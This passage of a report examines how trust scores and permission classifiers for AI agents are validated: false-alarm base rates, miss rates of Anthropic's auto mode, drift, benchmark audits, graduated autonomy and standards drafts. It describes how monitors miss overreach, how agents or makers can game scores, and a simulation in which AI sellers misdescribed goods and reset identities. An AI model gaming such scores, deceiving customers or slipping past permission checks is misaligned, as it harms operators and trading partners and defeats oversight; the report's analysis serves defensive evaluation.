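| 1 in 10 | 96% | 0.04 |

At the lowest of these base rates, catching more unacceptable actions would hardly help. Even a scorer that caught all of them would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 2.4%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 0.4% to about 0.008%, or one in 12,000.

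Computer security researchers met this problem long before AI agents. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer installation producing a million audit records a day and suffering two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it could raise a false alarm on only one in 100,000 harmless records for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson expected that a security officer who received mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore them. His intrusion figures were assumptions too, but whenever intrusions are rare, the false alarm rate largely determines what share of alarms are real.

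Many tests of agent scorers hide how many alarms would be false in ordinary work, because their test sets contain far more bad cases. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of systems that look for compromised or abnormal agents in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. They also tested a logistic regression that scores whole runs. Its AUROC was a respectable 0.879, but if 2% of runs were attacks, only 7.6% of its alarms would be real. That figure ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many of the harmless runs were hard to tell from attacks.

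*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) acknowledges the same effect in its own results. Between 97% and 99% of its detector's flags were correct, but 87% of the test runs were failures, a rate that "no real deployment matches", according to the paper. Its main threshold allows a 10% false alarm rate. If 5% of runs failed, only about a third of the flags at that threshold would be correct, even if the detector caught every failure.

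*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can foresee an agent's unethical actions, and its pass mark accounts for the base rate. To pass, a model must miss no more than 25% of bad cases, and at least 70% of its flags must be correct, assuming that 8% of cases are bad. None of the tested models met both conditions. The 8% comes from the rate of malicious requests by users, which the paper describes as only a proxy for misconduct by models.

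A low share of real alarms matters less when false alarms take little time to handle. In auto mode, the agent usually has to retry only once after a false alarm. If a retry took half a minute, 48 false alarms for each unacceptable action stopped would add 24 minutes, which is well worth it if the action would have deleted a production database. If an analyst had to spend 20 minutes on every alarm, stopping the same action would take about 16 hours of work.

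### What a clean record shows

An operator may have no alarms to judge, only a long record without harm. If each action has a probability p of causing harm and the actions are independent, the chance of no harm in n actions is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the highest harm rate that a clean record leaves open is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 harmless actions, an agent's true rate of harmful actions could still be about 1 in 333. At that rate, an agent taking 500 actions a day would cause harm about three times every two days. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, an operator would need about 30,000 harmless actions.

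Repeated tests often provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack three Claude models in auto mode by planting instructions in material the agents would read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the models. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate of such attacks against each model could still be as high as 0.4%. But the attempts consisted of 72 scenarios, each run 10 times. If all ten runs of a scenario always ended the same way, the evidence would amount to only 72 independent attempts, and the true rate could be as high as 4%.

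The result also doesn't show how much auto mode contributed. With no permission checks, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks left to stop. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, and attacks designed for the newer ones might have succeeded more often.

A clean record also leaves out undiscovered harm and the harm that blocked actions would have caused. An agent that attempted ten ruinous deletions and was stopped each time may have no recorded damage, but it would soon cause some if an operator relied on that record and removed the control.

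### A miss rate from 52 cases

Anthropic measured auto mode's 17% miss rate on 52 real cases of overreach, which corresponds to 9 misses. Another 52 cases of the same kind could easily have produced 6 misses or 13. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of true rates that fit the result. With p̂ as the measured rate, n as the number of cases and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

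(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 9 misses in 52 cases, the interval runs from about 9% to 30%. An operator who expects 100 attempts at overreach should plan for about 9 to 30 of them to get through. To narrow the range to about three percentage points on either side of 17%, Anthropic would need about 600 cases.

The interval accounts only for chance. It assumes that the 52 cases are a random sample of the overreach an operator will face, but they all come from one company and leave out any overreach that nobody noticed.

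### An independent test of auto mode

Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich ran the independent test that BestHub's article summarised. For *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), they wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the limits of the permission often weren't. The requests covered four kinds of maintenance: deleting old branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. For each kind, they combined four levels of precision, four of breadth and two of risk. For example, the user might name the exact job to cancel or say only that a stale job "could use attention".

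The researchers used a rule to determine in advance which targets the user had authorised for each request. They then gave the requests to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which worked in isolated containers with mock tools. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Claude Opus compared each action with the list of authorised targets. A human reviewer checked a sample of 50 of its verdicts and agreed with 44.

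Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unauthorised actions, a miss rate of 81%, with a 95% interval of 74% to 87%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable actions, a false alarm rate of about 20%. Reversing the reviewer's six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%.

Ji and colleagues consider the 81% compatible with Anthropic's 17% because the two tests used different work. Anthropic's cases came from ordinary sessions in which an agent went too far. The independent test deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets close together, where mistakes are easiest. It also counted every unauthorised action, including those a busy employee might never notice. The 81% describes the whole permission system. The classifier alone had a lower miss rate, though still far above 17%.

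An operator's own miss rate could differ from both figures. If a quarter of their unacceptable actions resembled those in the independent test and the rest resembled Anthropic's, the combined miss rate would be about 33%. The rate might be lower if users name exact targets, and higher if teams share a cluster full of similarly named jobs.

The researchers also compared complete tasks, and the agent finished 32.8% safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks, a difference of four tasks in 128. With only one run per request, chance could explain the difference. The study was also limited to one model, artificial systems and an April 2026 version of auto mode.

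Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied to the study directly. Its August 2026 announcement describes several other tests and later improvements to the classifier, but doesn't mention these scenarios, so the newer version's miss rate on them is unknown.

Other approval systems show the same sensitivity to the test set. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested six existing systems on two sets of coding tasks. On the first, harm occurred in 14.8% to 21.2% of tasks, depending on the system. On the second, in which the harm lay in code that an innocent-looking command would run, it occurred in 35.3% to 94.1%. (One of the six was auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the results don't measure Anthropic's product.)

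The second set also pairs each dangerous task with a "safe twin" that has the same request and command but runs harmless code. Without the twins, a system that blocked everything would look perfect. Wu and colleagues found that systems judging only the text blocked dangerous commands and their twins alike. Their own system first runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace and shows the reviewing model what changed. It allowed harm in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and blocked only 1.0% of the twins. The researchers designed both the system and the second test set, so another team would need to confirm the system's advantage.

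### When the agent, its tools or the scorer changes

A test result can also go out of date, for example when the agent changes. Statisticians call this drift. *CURA* (2026), which proposes alarms for agents that operate computers, compares two agents on the same 361 tasks. When the stronger agent claimed to have finished a task, it was right 80.7% of the time, but the weaker agent was right only 44.9% of the time. An operator who assumed the weaker agent's claims were as reliable as the stronger agent's would be badly wrong. The weaker agent admitted failure 142 times and the stronger agent never did, so an admission of failure would be a useful signal only with the weaker agent.

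Even a change for the better can upset a scorer. If an update cuts an agent's unacceptable actions from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the share of auto mode's alarms that are real falls from 17% to 2%, although the classifier is the same. Stated probabilities become too high as well. An engineer can correct them by adjusting the odds, which are p / (1 − p):

new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

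An action with a stated risk of 50% has odds of 1. After the update, its odds would be about 0.1 and its risk about 9%. This correction works only if unacceptable actions have become rarer without changing in kind, but a new model may well make new kinds of mistakes.

Scorers trained on one set of tools have trouble with new ones. Abbasi and colleagues compared their detectors while reducing the share of tool calls that involved tools seen in training. When that share fell below about half, the detectors' ranking reversed, so an operator who had picked the best one on familiar tools would have picked badly. Randomly hiding some of the tool names during training largely removed the reversal, because the detectors learned to work without them.

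Detectors transferred even less well to a different collection of runs. Those trained on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic runs, did no better than guessing on AgentDojo, a collection of recorded runs by five models, with every AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52. One type of detector had reached 0.996 when trained and tested within AgentDojo. Within each collection, superficial features such as fixed attack phrases separated the attacks from the harmless runs, but those features didn't help in the other collection.

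AlignmentCheck, a prompted model that wasn't trained on either collection, did much better, with an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo. But if 2% of runs were attacks, only 9.6% of the alarms from its default rule would correspond to attacks.

The scorer also changes. Since publishing the 17% figure, Anthropic has added rules on data sharing and given the classifier more context, so the figure describes a version that customers no longer use. If an agent's score counts flagged actions, an update that makes the scorer flag more of them will lower the score even if the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. An operator who compares this month's score with last month's may then mistake the effect of the update for worse behaviour.

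### Errors in the benchmark scores

An operator who checks a trust score against benchmark results also depends on those results being right. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) audits recorded passes on two benchmarks. Its "trust layer" checks benchmark results rather than scoring agents. It leaves each benchmark score unchanged and reports beside it whether the result passed four checks. One reruns the benchmark's own grader on the saved output. Another traces the answer to work the agent did, and a third compares the agent's final claim with the regraded result. The last repeats the task five times to see whether the result stays in the same band (pass, partial or fail).

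The researchers applied the checks to five agents on each of two benchmarks, Agents' Last Exam (long professional tasks) and Terminal-Bench (command-line work). A passing run can fail more than one check.

| Result of the audit | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded passes | 84 | 180 |
| Not confirmed by the grader | 34 | 24 |
| No traceable work behind the answer | 31 | 19 |
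| Seriously false final claim | 7 | 12 |
| Result changed between runs | 20 | 68 |
| Cleared all four checks | 19 (22.6%) | 76 (42.2%) |

The 95% intervals for the two final shares are 15% to 33% and 35% to 50%. The audit is strict, and a pass that fails it isn't necessarily wrong. Some passes on Agents' Last Exam failed the first check only because the grader couldn't run offline. Without them, the share that cleared all four checks would be 25.7%. An unstable pass may also be a real success that the agent can't reliably repeat. On 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 at least once in five runs but only 12 every time. A pass in a single run doesn't show which of those 24 tasks the agent can pass reliably.

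Five runs are a small sample. In one series of repeats, 25% of Sonnet's 87 tasks changed band. In a separate series of 50 of the same tasks, 46% changed band.

In the Terminal-Bench results, the share of passes that cleared all four checks rose from older to newer models, from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 37.8% for GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 47.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 57.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. The intervals overlap in both pairs, so neither rise is certain, but an operator would have no reason to assume that the old model's figure still applied to the new one.

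### What a sound validation would include

Before testing, the operator should decide what the score rates, which outcome counts as unacceptable and which threshold will apply. A threshold chosen after seeing the test results will look better than it is. The test cases should differ from the training cases as much as future work will, with later dates, other tasks and some unfamiliar tools. Abbasi and colleagues cite a study in which splitting the data at random raised the AUROC by up to 25.8 points, compared with keeping all the data from each task in either the training set or the test set.

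The test set needs harmless cases that closely resemble the harmful ones, as in the safe twins. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) places each of 40 test scenarios in four authorisation contexts, so a scorer that uses only the operation can't do well. The paper warns that the resulting 160 inputs aren't independent scenarios. Margins of error should be based on the 40 scenarios.

Ordinary traffic is enough to measure false alarms, but usually not misses. Suppose an operator reviews every alarm from a million actions and confirms 83, then reads 3,000 randomly chosen actions that the scorer allowed and finds nothing wrong. By the rule for clean records, up to 1 in 1,000 of the allowed actions could still be unacceptable. That would mean nearly 1,000 misses against 83 catches, a miss rate of 92%. A useful estimate of the miss rate therefore requires staged unacceptable actions on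 copies of real systems, along with the few confirmed incidents.

The results should give both error rates with their intervals, and the share of alarms that would be correct at several plausible base rates. If the scores are probabilities, the operator also needs a table comparing predicted and observed risks, and the Brier scores of the scorer and of a constant guess. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends choosing a threshold based on the number of alarms a team can handle, which an operator can estimate without knowing the base rate.

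The operator should repeat the test after any change to the scorer or to the agent's model, instructions or tools. Using the same staged cases each time makes the versions comparable. But developers who see those cases will gradually tune the scorer to them, so someone else should keep a second set that the developers never see.

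## How a score is turned into permissions

The fifth premise is that the score thresholds for each action match its stakes. A score has no effect until an operator decides what an agent may do at each value, and that decision depends on both how likely an action is to go wrong and how much harm it could do.

### The expected-loss rule

Suppose an action scorer gives a calibrated probability of harm p, the harm would cost L, and it costs c to have a person review the action. If the reviewer catches every harmful action, the operator should let an action through unreviewed only if

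p × L < c

The left side is the expected loss, which is the average loss per action if many such actions are let through. The table applies the rule to two actions that each carry a 0.1% risk and cost $5 to review. The last column is c/L, the risk above which a review costs less than the expected loss.

| Loss if the action causes harm | Expected loss | Decision | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0.10 | Let it through | 5% |
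| $1 million | $1,000 | Review it | 0.0005% (1 in 200,000) |

The two actions need different thresholds. With a 5% threshold, the operator would let through million-dollar actions with expected losses of nearly $50,000, while with a threshold of 1 in 200,000, it would pay $5 to avoid an expected loss of a twentieth of a cent on the other action.

If a reviewer catches only a share r of harmful actions, the review saves r × p × L. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, reviewing the million-dollar action would still be worthwhile, saving $136 for $5, but $864 of the expected loss would remain. Blocking the action or trying it on a copy first might be better. *AgentTrust* (2026) proposes a check on every tool call, with four possible verdicts: allow, warn, block and escalate to a person.

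The rule also needs better evidence as the stakes rise. To rule out a risk above 1 in 200,000, an operator would need a record of about 600,000 actions of the same kind, all harmless. Few operators could collect such a record for million-dollar actions, so always requiring review for them is easier to justify than setting a threshold.

*SoK* (2025), a review of research on agent security, proposes a different rule, which allows an action only if its risk is below the current level of trust. The risk is the largest of three quantities: how confidential the data are, how hard the action is to reverse and how far its effects could spread. A catastrophic deletion therefore counts as high-risk even if it reveals no secrets. But the review measures confidentiality in bits of leaked information and reversibility partly by the cost of restoring the system, so somebody has to convert these measures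 to the same scale as trust. The expected-loss rule has the same difficulty with harms that have no obvious price, such as a leaked medical record.

### Graduated autonomy

Under graduated autonomy, an agent starts with few permissions and gains more as its agent score rises. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, published in August 2026, describes such an architecture for Amazon's cloud customers. The architecture scores an agent from 0 to 100 based on its last 50 actions, using hand-set weights of 25% for accuracy, 20% each for safety, consistency and compliance, and 15% for efficiency.

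| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | Read and list only |
| Supervised | 41–70 | Also write, with a person approving high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | Everything, with an audit only afterwards |

Every new agent starts on probation. To move up, its score has to stay at least five points above the next tier's lower limit for a full window of 50 actions, while demotion happens at the limit. The gap stops an agent near a boundary from switching back and forth between tiers. A gateway outside the agent's own process enforces the tier, so the agent can't ignore it. When one agent delegates an action to another, the lowest tier in the chain applies.

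With these weights alone, an agent that scored zero on safety and 100 on everything else would total 80 and count as "trusted". AWS therefore sets a separate minimum for safety and demotes any agent that falls below it. Operators' refusals also limit the safety score, so an agent can't score above 70 on safety if operators reject 30% of its proposed actions.

Fifty actions are little evidence for such large changes in access. An agent that does something unacceptable once in 100 actions has a 61% chance of getting through 50 without doing so. Even a window with no unacceptable actions is consistent with a rate of about 6%, and at that rate a $5 review pays for itself whenever the possible loss exceeds about $85. Yet the top tier removes advance review for every kind of action. An agent on probation can only read, so its first promotion lets it write even though its record contains no writing.

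AWS offers no evidence that the architecture reduces harm. It doesn't compare incidents before and after adoption, or under graduated and fixed permissions. It presents the weights and tier limits as a starting template.

*The Agentic Company OS* (2026) avoids the problem with probation by setting permissions separately for each skill. A sales agent might assess potential customers with full autonomy but only produce drafts for contract negotiations. The drafts provide evidence of its negotiating skill without putting anything at risk. Legal commitments and large refunds require approval regardless of the agent's record. The paper doesn't specify how results should raise or lower the agent's autonomy in a skill.

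*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives a rule for turning a score into permissions. An agent can move up in a skill only if people correct a small enough share of its outputs, that share is lower than it was three evaluation periods earlier, and a person authorises the promotion. Demotion is automatic. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate may mean reviewers have stopped checking, and recommend testing reviewers with planted cases. In their company's small pilot, a model graded the quality of an agent's answers. The pilot didn't test the promotion rule or measure harm.

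### Slow to promote, quick to demote

How well AWS's rule of slow promotion and immediate demotion protects against misuse of authority depends on what triggers the demotion. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of a policy of this type. The policy combines trust, stability and risk into a readiness score between 0 and 1, which corresponds to one of six levels of authority. The level rises by one step after three consecutive readings at least 0.05 above the current level's upper limit. It falls only when readiness drops by more than 0.10 between two readings.

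The researchers generated 100 artificial histories in which an agent's condition worsened over 20 readings. They counted how many of those readings came while the agent had more authority than its readiness justified. For comparison, they tested a symmetric policy that required three consecutive readings to move in either direction.

| How the decline arrived | Quick-demotion policy | Symmetric policy |
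|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| Over 5 readings | 18.9 | 10.1 |
| Over 10 readings | 18.2 | 10.3 |
| Over 20 readings | 15.9 | 9.9 |

The quick-demotion policy responded almost at once to a sudden collapse but hardly at all to a gradual one of the same size, because no single drop was large enough to trigger it. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger based on the level of readiness, but they haven't tested it. AWS's architecture already demotes an agent when its score reaches a tier's lower limit, so it should avoid this failure. The simulation involved no real agent and the levels carried no permissions, so it shows how the rule behaves but not whether it prevents damage.

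### The AGTP-TRUST draft

A company that deals with another company's agent may have no record of its own on which to base a score. Hood's draft, AGTP-TRUST, specifies how an outside body could issue agent scores for others to use. AGTP is the Agent Transfer Protocol, Hood's wider proposal for communication between agents. The version of 30 October 2026 is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It is not a standard, and Hood describes it as an early working draft with placeholders.

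The score runs from 0 to 1. At 0, others should treat the agent as if its registration had ended. New agents should start between 0.40 and 0.60, and issuers should rarely award a 1. The issuer signs the score together with the time of calculation so that nobody can alter the score or attach a new date to an old one. A score without a time counts as missing.

Hood recommends a maximum age for the score that depends on what the agent wants to do.

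| Operation | Maximum age of the score |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching | 24 hours |
| Running something with no outside effect | 1 hour |
| Writing data or making other outside changes | 5 minutes |
| Delegating elevated authority | 1 minute |
| Purchases and other financial transactions | 30 seconds |

These limits adjust how old a score can be according to the stakes, but they don't adjust the score required. They are also hard to meet on the recommended schedule for issuers, which allows up to five minutes between updates for agents that make purchases. With updates five minutes apart, a score would be recent enough for a purchase only 10% of the time. Even a recent score can't reflect harm that nobody has discovered yet.

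The draft is modelled on credit bureaus. Several issuers may score the same agent, each with its own formula, and whoever relies on a score chooses which issuers to recognise. Hood invites bureaus such as Experian and Equifax to take part. He recommends that issuers publish their method and weights, but he also calls the formula the issuer's intellectual property, so an issuer may be reluctant to publish it.

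Two of Hood's warnings apply to many of the agent scores described earlier. In a linear average, a good result on one measure can compensate for a bad result on any other, so he recommends that a low value on an essential measure, such as evidence of an agent's origin, dominate the total. He also warns against "reflexive" scores, which mainly measure compliance with the issuer's own policies. Such a score shows whether the issuer approves of the agent, which doesn't establish that the agent behaves well.

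AGTP-TRUST lets whoever relies on a score decide how to convert it into permissions. One of Hood's examples accepts every request from agents above a threshold and sends the rest to a person. A sample rule in Microsoft's toolkit also admits top-tier agents unconditionally. Under the expected-loss rule, neither policy is safe unless another control limits what those agents can request.

### ERC-8004's feedback and validation

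*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a proposed standard for agents that find and hire one another through the Ethereum blockchain and compatible networks. It states that security should be "proportional to value at risk", from low-risk tasks such as ordering pizza to high-risk ones such as medical diagnosis. The standard has one registry that gives each agent an identity and two that hold evidence about its work.

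| | Feedback registry | Validation registry |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the evidence | The agent's clients | A validator that the agent's owner asks |
| What it contains | A rating, with optional tags and supporting files | A result from 0 to 100, with optional evidence |
| How the evidence arises | The client's own opinion | For example, running the job again or checking a cryptographic proof |
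| Main weakness | The rater may have seen little or nothing of the work | The owner chooses which jobs to submit |

Validation can provide stronger evidence because it examines the work itself. But a proof that a program ran correctly doesn't show that anyone authorised what it did. An owner could also submit only the jobs they expect will pass.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the system on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. It found more than 150,000 feedback records but no confirmed deployment on the main networks of the validation registry, the part intended for high stakes. Between 98.7% and 100% of the feedback, depending on the blockchain, came without proof of payment or a link to a task.

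An early draft of the proposal limited ratings to 0–100 and required the agent to authorise each client's feedback in advance. The deployed version dropped both conditions. Clients now use the same field for ratings, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. Even among entries tagged "review", some ratings appear to be out of 5 and others out of 100. A threshold of 90 has no consistent meaning when applied to an average of such numbers.

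A commenter in the official discussion of *ERC-8004* pointed out another gap. An agent's identity doesn't include its underlying model, so the agent would keep its ratings if its model were changed.

### One number or several

A single number is easy to send to another organisation and compare with a threshold, but it can hide the weakness that matters. *AgentAudit* (2026) caps an agent's score on a task at 30 out of 100 after a critical failure, however well it did otherwise. In its tests, GPT-5 hit this cap on two of nine tasks, one of which involved an email attack with planted instructions. It still averaged 80.6 across all nine because high scores on the other tasks offset the two capped ones.

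Weber and Taneja keep six separate measures for this reason. When their agent handled requests on an unfamiliar topic, its average quality was still 0.930 out of 1, but its score for giving a clear and realistic next step was 0.770. Someone who saw only the average would have had little reason to look further.

*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) combines the two approaches. Each capability, such as writing to a database, has its own thresholds for the total score and for the measures relevant to it. The system checks these scores at every step and withdraws the capability if any of them falls below its threshold.

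More thresholds also mean more wrongful refusals. If an agent has to pass five independent checks and each wrongly rejects 2% of suitable agents, about 10% of suitable agents will fail at least one. The operator also needs enough evidence to set every threshold, so it makes sense to require only the measures that bear on the permission. An agent shouldn't be denied read access because its efficiency score is poor, but a poor record of staying within authorised limits is a good reason to deny it permission to delete.

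### Tightening and loosening

If a trust score can only tighten permissions, the operator sets a fixed limit on the agent's access and the system adds restrictions when the score is low. A wrongly high score then can't give the agent access beyond that limit. If the score can also loosen permissions, a wrongly high score gives the agent extra access, so attackers have a reason to influence it.

*ATrust* (2026) presents a defence that can widen what an agent is allowed to trust during a task. Attackers can exploit this ability to loosen restrictions, though attacks aimed at it succeeded at most 12.11% of the time, compared with 50.19% for attacks on an undefended agent.

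Never loosening an agent's restrictions also has a cost. If an operator reviews 1,000 actions a day at $5 each, and each action has a 0.1% risk of a $100 loss, then by the expected-loss rule the operator spends $5,000 a day to avoid $100 a day in expected losses. When actions are reversible and the potential losses are small, a good record is a sensible reason to stop reviewing each one. When the potential losses are very large, the operator can let a low score add restrictions but keep the review however high the score is. AWS notes in a separate article on claims processing that most agents in production don't start fully autonomous and that many never will be.

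An operator can also limit the total amount at risk. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) argue in *AgentValve* that a buyer whose payments grow with a seller's reputation could lose an unlimited amount to a seller with fake ratings. In their system, agents extend limited amounts of credit to one another, and a payment goes through only if a chain of these credit links has enough unused credit. If honest agents have two $10 links to a dishonest group, they can have at most $20 at risk with that group at any time, no matter how many identities the group invents or how highly its members rate one another. No threshold on a reputation score can guarantee such a limit when the reputation is false.

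### Contesting a wrong score

An agent may lose permissions because of a false alarm, a mistaken client or an incident that another agent caused. If the agent's owner also operates it, the owner can correct the log and recalculate the score. An outside issuer or a public registry makes this much harder.

The ERC-8004 text published by Ethereum lets only the client who gave a piece of feedback revoke it. Anyone may attach a response, so the owner could show that it had paid a refund. But a response doesn't change the registry's built-in average, which covers all feedback that clients haven't revoked. The original record also stays on the blockchain permanently.

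Hood lists dispute resolution among the strengths of credit bureaus, but AGTP-TRUST defines no such process for agents. An agent's owner could ask whoever relies on the score to use another issuer, but they can refuse. If the issuer publishes the separate measures behind the total, the owner can see which ones are low. AWS's architecture lets operators ask for a plain-English explanation of any decision, but the article describes no way to appeal a decision.

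A useful appeal would give the owner the logged actions behind the score and have someone other than the original scorer review them. The reviewer would need authority to change the label, since an explanation alone would not correct the error. The issuer would then have to recalculate the score and notify those who had relied on the old one. Owners would also need to provide evidence, because they have as much reason to contest a correct score as a wrong one.

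Correcting an agent's score may not restore its permissions. In the policy that Shihab and colleagues simulated, two agents with the same current readings can have different levels of authority because their histories differ. If a false reading drops an agent from level 4 to level 1, the agent needs at least nine good readings to return to level 4, even if its true condition never changed. A successful appeal therefore has to reset the level as well as the score.

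## How agents and their makers can raise a score without being more trustworthy

The sixth premise is that agents and their makers do not change their conduct just to raise the score. When agents' access, work or money depends on a score, a higher score is valuable in itself. Most known attacks target agent scores, which carry a reputation from one job to the next, but scores for single tasks can also be gamed.

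A maker can tune an agent to the scoring formula. In Microsoft's toolkit, every completed task raises an agent's compliance score, so a maker could split each job into many small tasks to raise the score more for the same work. The maker might see this as ordinary product improvement. Under Hood's draft, issuers should award a perfect score only rarely, but an issuer that charged the agents it rated would have a reason to give them high scores.

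An agent can also inflate its own score without its maker intending it. This may happen if its training rewards a high score, or if it is told to maximise profit and profit depends on ratings.

Outsiders can corrupt the evidence behind a score. A rival can post bad ratings, a friend can post good ones, and someone with access to the behaviour log can delete refusals. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, point out that a digital signature shows who wrote a log entry but doesn't stop the log's operator from deleting it. They propose storing a cryptographic fingerprint of the records on a blockchain, where no single party can remove it. The fingerprint would reveal later changes to the records, but not entries that were false from the start.

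### Gaming and real improvement

Some ways of raising a score also make an agent more trustworthy, such as teaching it to ask before it deletes shared files.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe gaming as a contest between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury chooses a rule for accepting or rejecting people on the basis of their features. The Contestant learns about the rule and may change their features before the decision. If f is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and c(x, y) is the cost of changing features x into y in the same units, the Contestant chooses y to maximise

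f(y) − c(x, y)

The Contestant therefore changes its features only when it gains more from acceptance than it loses by changing them. The Jury wants its verdict to be correct for the original features, so every change counts as gaming in this model.

Hardt and colleagues found efficient, nearly optimal rules under some assumptions about how much effort gaming takes, but the general problem is much harder. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, no efficient method can always find even a locally optimal rule, meaning one that no small change would improve. Engineers therefore can't count on computing a perfect formula to prevent gaming.

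*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds honest improvement and audits to the model. Its example is a loan applicant, but the same numbers, scaled up, fit an AI agent. Suppose an agent needs 60 more points to win a contract worth $10,000 to its maker. The maker can spend $6,000 on teaching the agent to respect its permissions, or $2,000 on splitting its jobs into small tasks. Either would add the 60 points, but only the first would change how the agent behaves.

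Now suppose the operator audits makers, and one caught gaming loses both the contract and a $10,000 deposit. If the chance of detection is p, gaming earns on average

$10,000 − $2,000 − $20,000p

| Chance of detection | Average gain from gaming | Gain from improving the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| 5% | $7,000 | $4,000 |
| 20% | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| 40% | $0 | $4,000 |

If the chance of detection is above 20%, improving the agent pays better than gaming the score. Gaming stops paying when the chance of detection, multiplied by the money lost by being caught instead of accepted, is at least as large as the money gaming saves ($4,000 here).

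A measure is prone to gaming when it is easy to change and changing it doesn't improve the agent's conduct. The "responsible" trait from Zhao and colleagues is an extreme case, because a maker could raise it by telling the agent to be polite. Surprise tests on copies of real systems are harder to game, since the easiest way to pass may be to behave well. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti argue that audits also let an operator keep using a measure that is informative but easy to fake. Without audits, the operator would have to give it little weight, and honest makers who do well on it would lose out.

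### How agents can exploit a reputation

An agent can build a record on small tasks and then cheat on a large one. Suppose an agent earns $1 on each of 200 honest purchases and then diverts a payment of $5,000. The theft brings in 25 times as much as all the honest work. The beta score doesn't account for the size of the theft, so it would fall only from 0.995 to 0.990. A moving average that updates slowly would recover after a few dozen good actions.

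If a bad record starts to hurt an agent, it can return under a new name. The agent gains from this whenever customers treat newcomers better than agents with bad records and that advantage is worth more than the cost of the new name.

Newcomers can also exploit the period before anyone has rated them. Slow ratings create similar opportunities later. If a bad rating takes a week to appear, every customer that week still sees the old score. A maker who plans to retire an agent next week has little reason to protect its reputation, because the agent has no future business to lose. Cabral and Hortaçsu found in 2010 that negative feedback about eBay sellers rose by 44% before they left.

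### A simulated market of AI sellers

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether AI sellers would exploit these weaknesses without being instructed to. In the simulation, ten sellers and ten buyers traded for ten rounds, and the researchers ran each version five times. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, played every buyer and seller. The researchers told the sellers that their sole objective was total profit and that they could advertise any quality, whatever they produced.

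Buyers saw the advertised quality, the price and the seller's thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts, but learned the true quality only after paying. The platform fixed the prices, so sellers could earn more mainly by misdescribing the goods.

| What the seller does | Cost | Price | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells high quality as high | $4 | $8 | $4 | $4 |
| Sells low quality as low | $2 | $3 | $1 | $1 |
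| Sells low quality as high | $2 | $8 | $6 | −$4 |

To measure intent, the researchers interviewed every seller in every round and kept the interviews out of the seller's memory. Each question offered two answers, one of them exploitative.

| Weakness | Exploitative answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | Sell low quality in the final round | 100% |
| New identity | Reset the identity to clear bad reviews | 63.4% |
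| No history yet | Sell low quality while buyers know nothing | 43.4% |
| Value imbalance (small deals before a large betrayal) | Cut prices to build a reputation quickly | 23.2% |
| Rating delay | Act dishonestly before ratings appear | 16.2% |

These figures are weak evidence of dishonest plans because of how the researchers worded the questions. The question about exit treated low quality as the opposite of honesty, although a seller can honestly advertise low-quality goods. The question about a new identity told sellers that they had earned many bad reviews through fraud, whether or not they had. The question about value imbalance asked about cutting prices, which is an ordinary business tactic and was impossible in this market.

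The sellers' conduct is better evidence. On average, 26.2% of the units they listed as high quality were not, and together the sellers switched to a new identity 10.6 times per run, or about once per seller.

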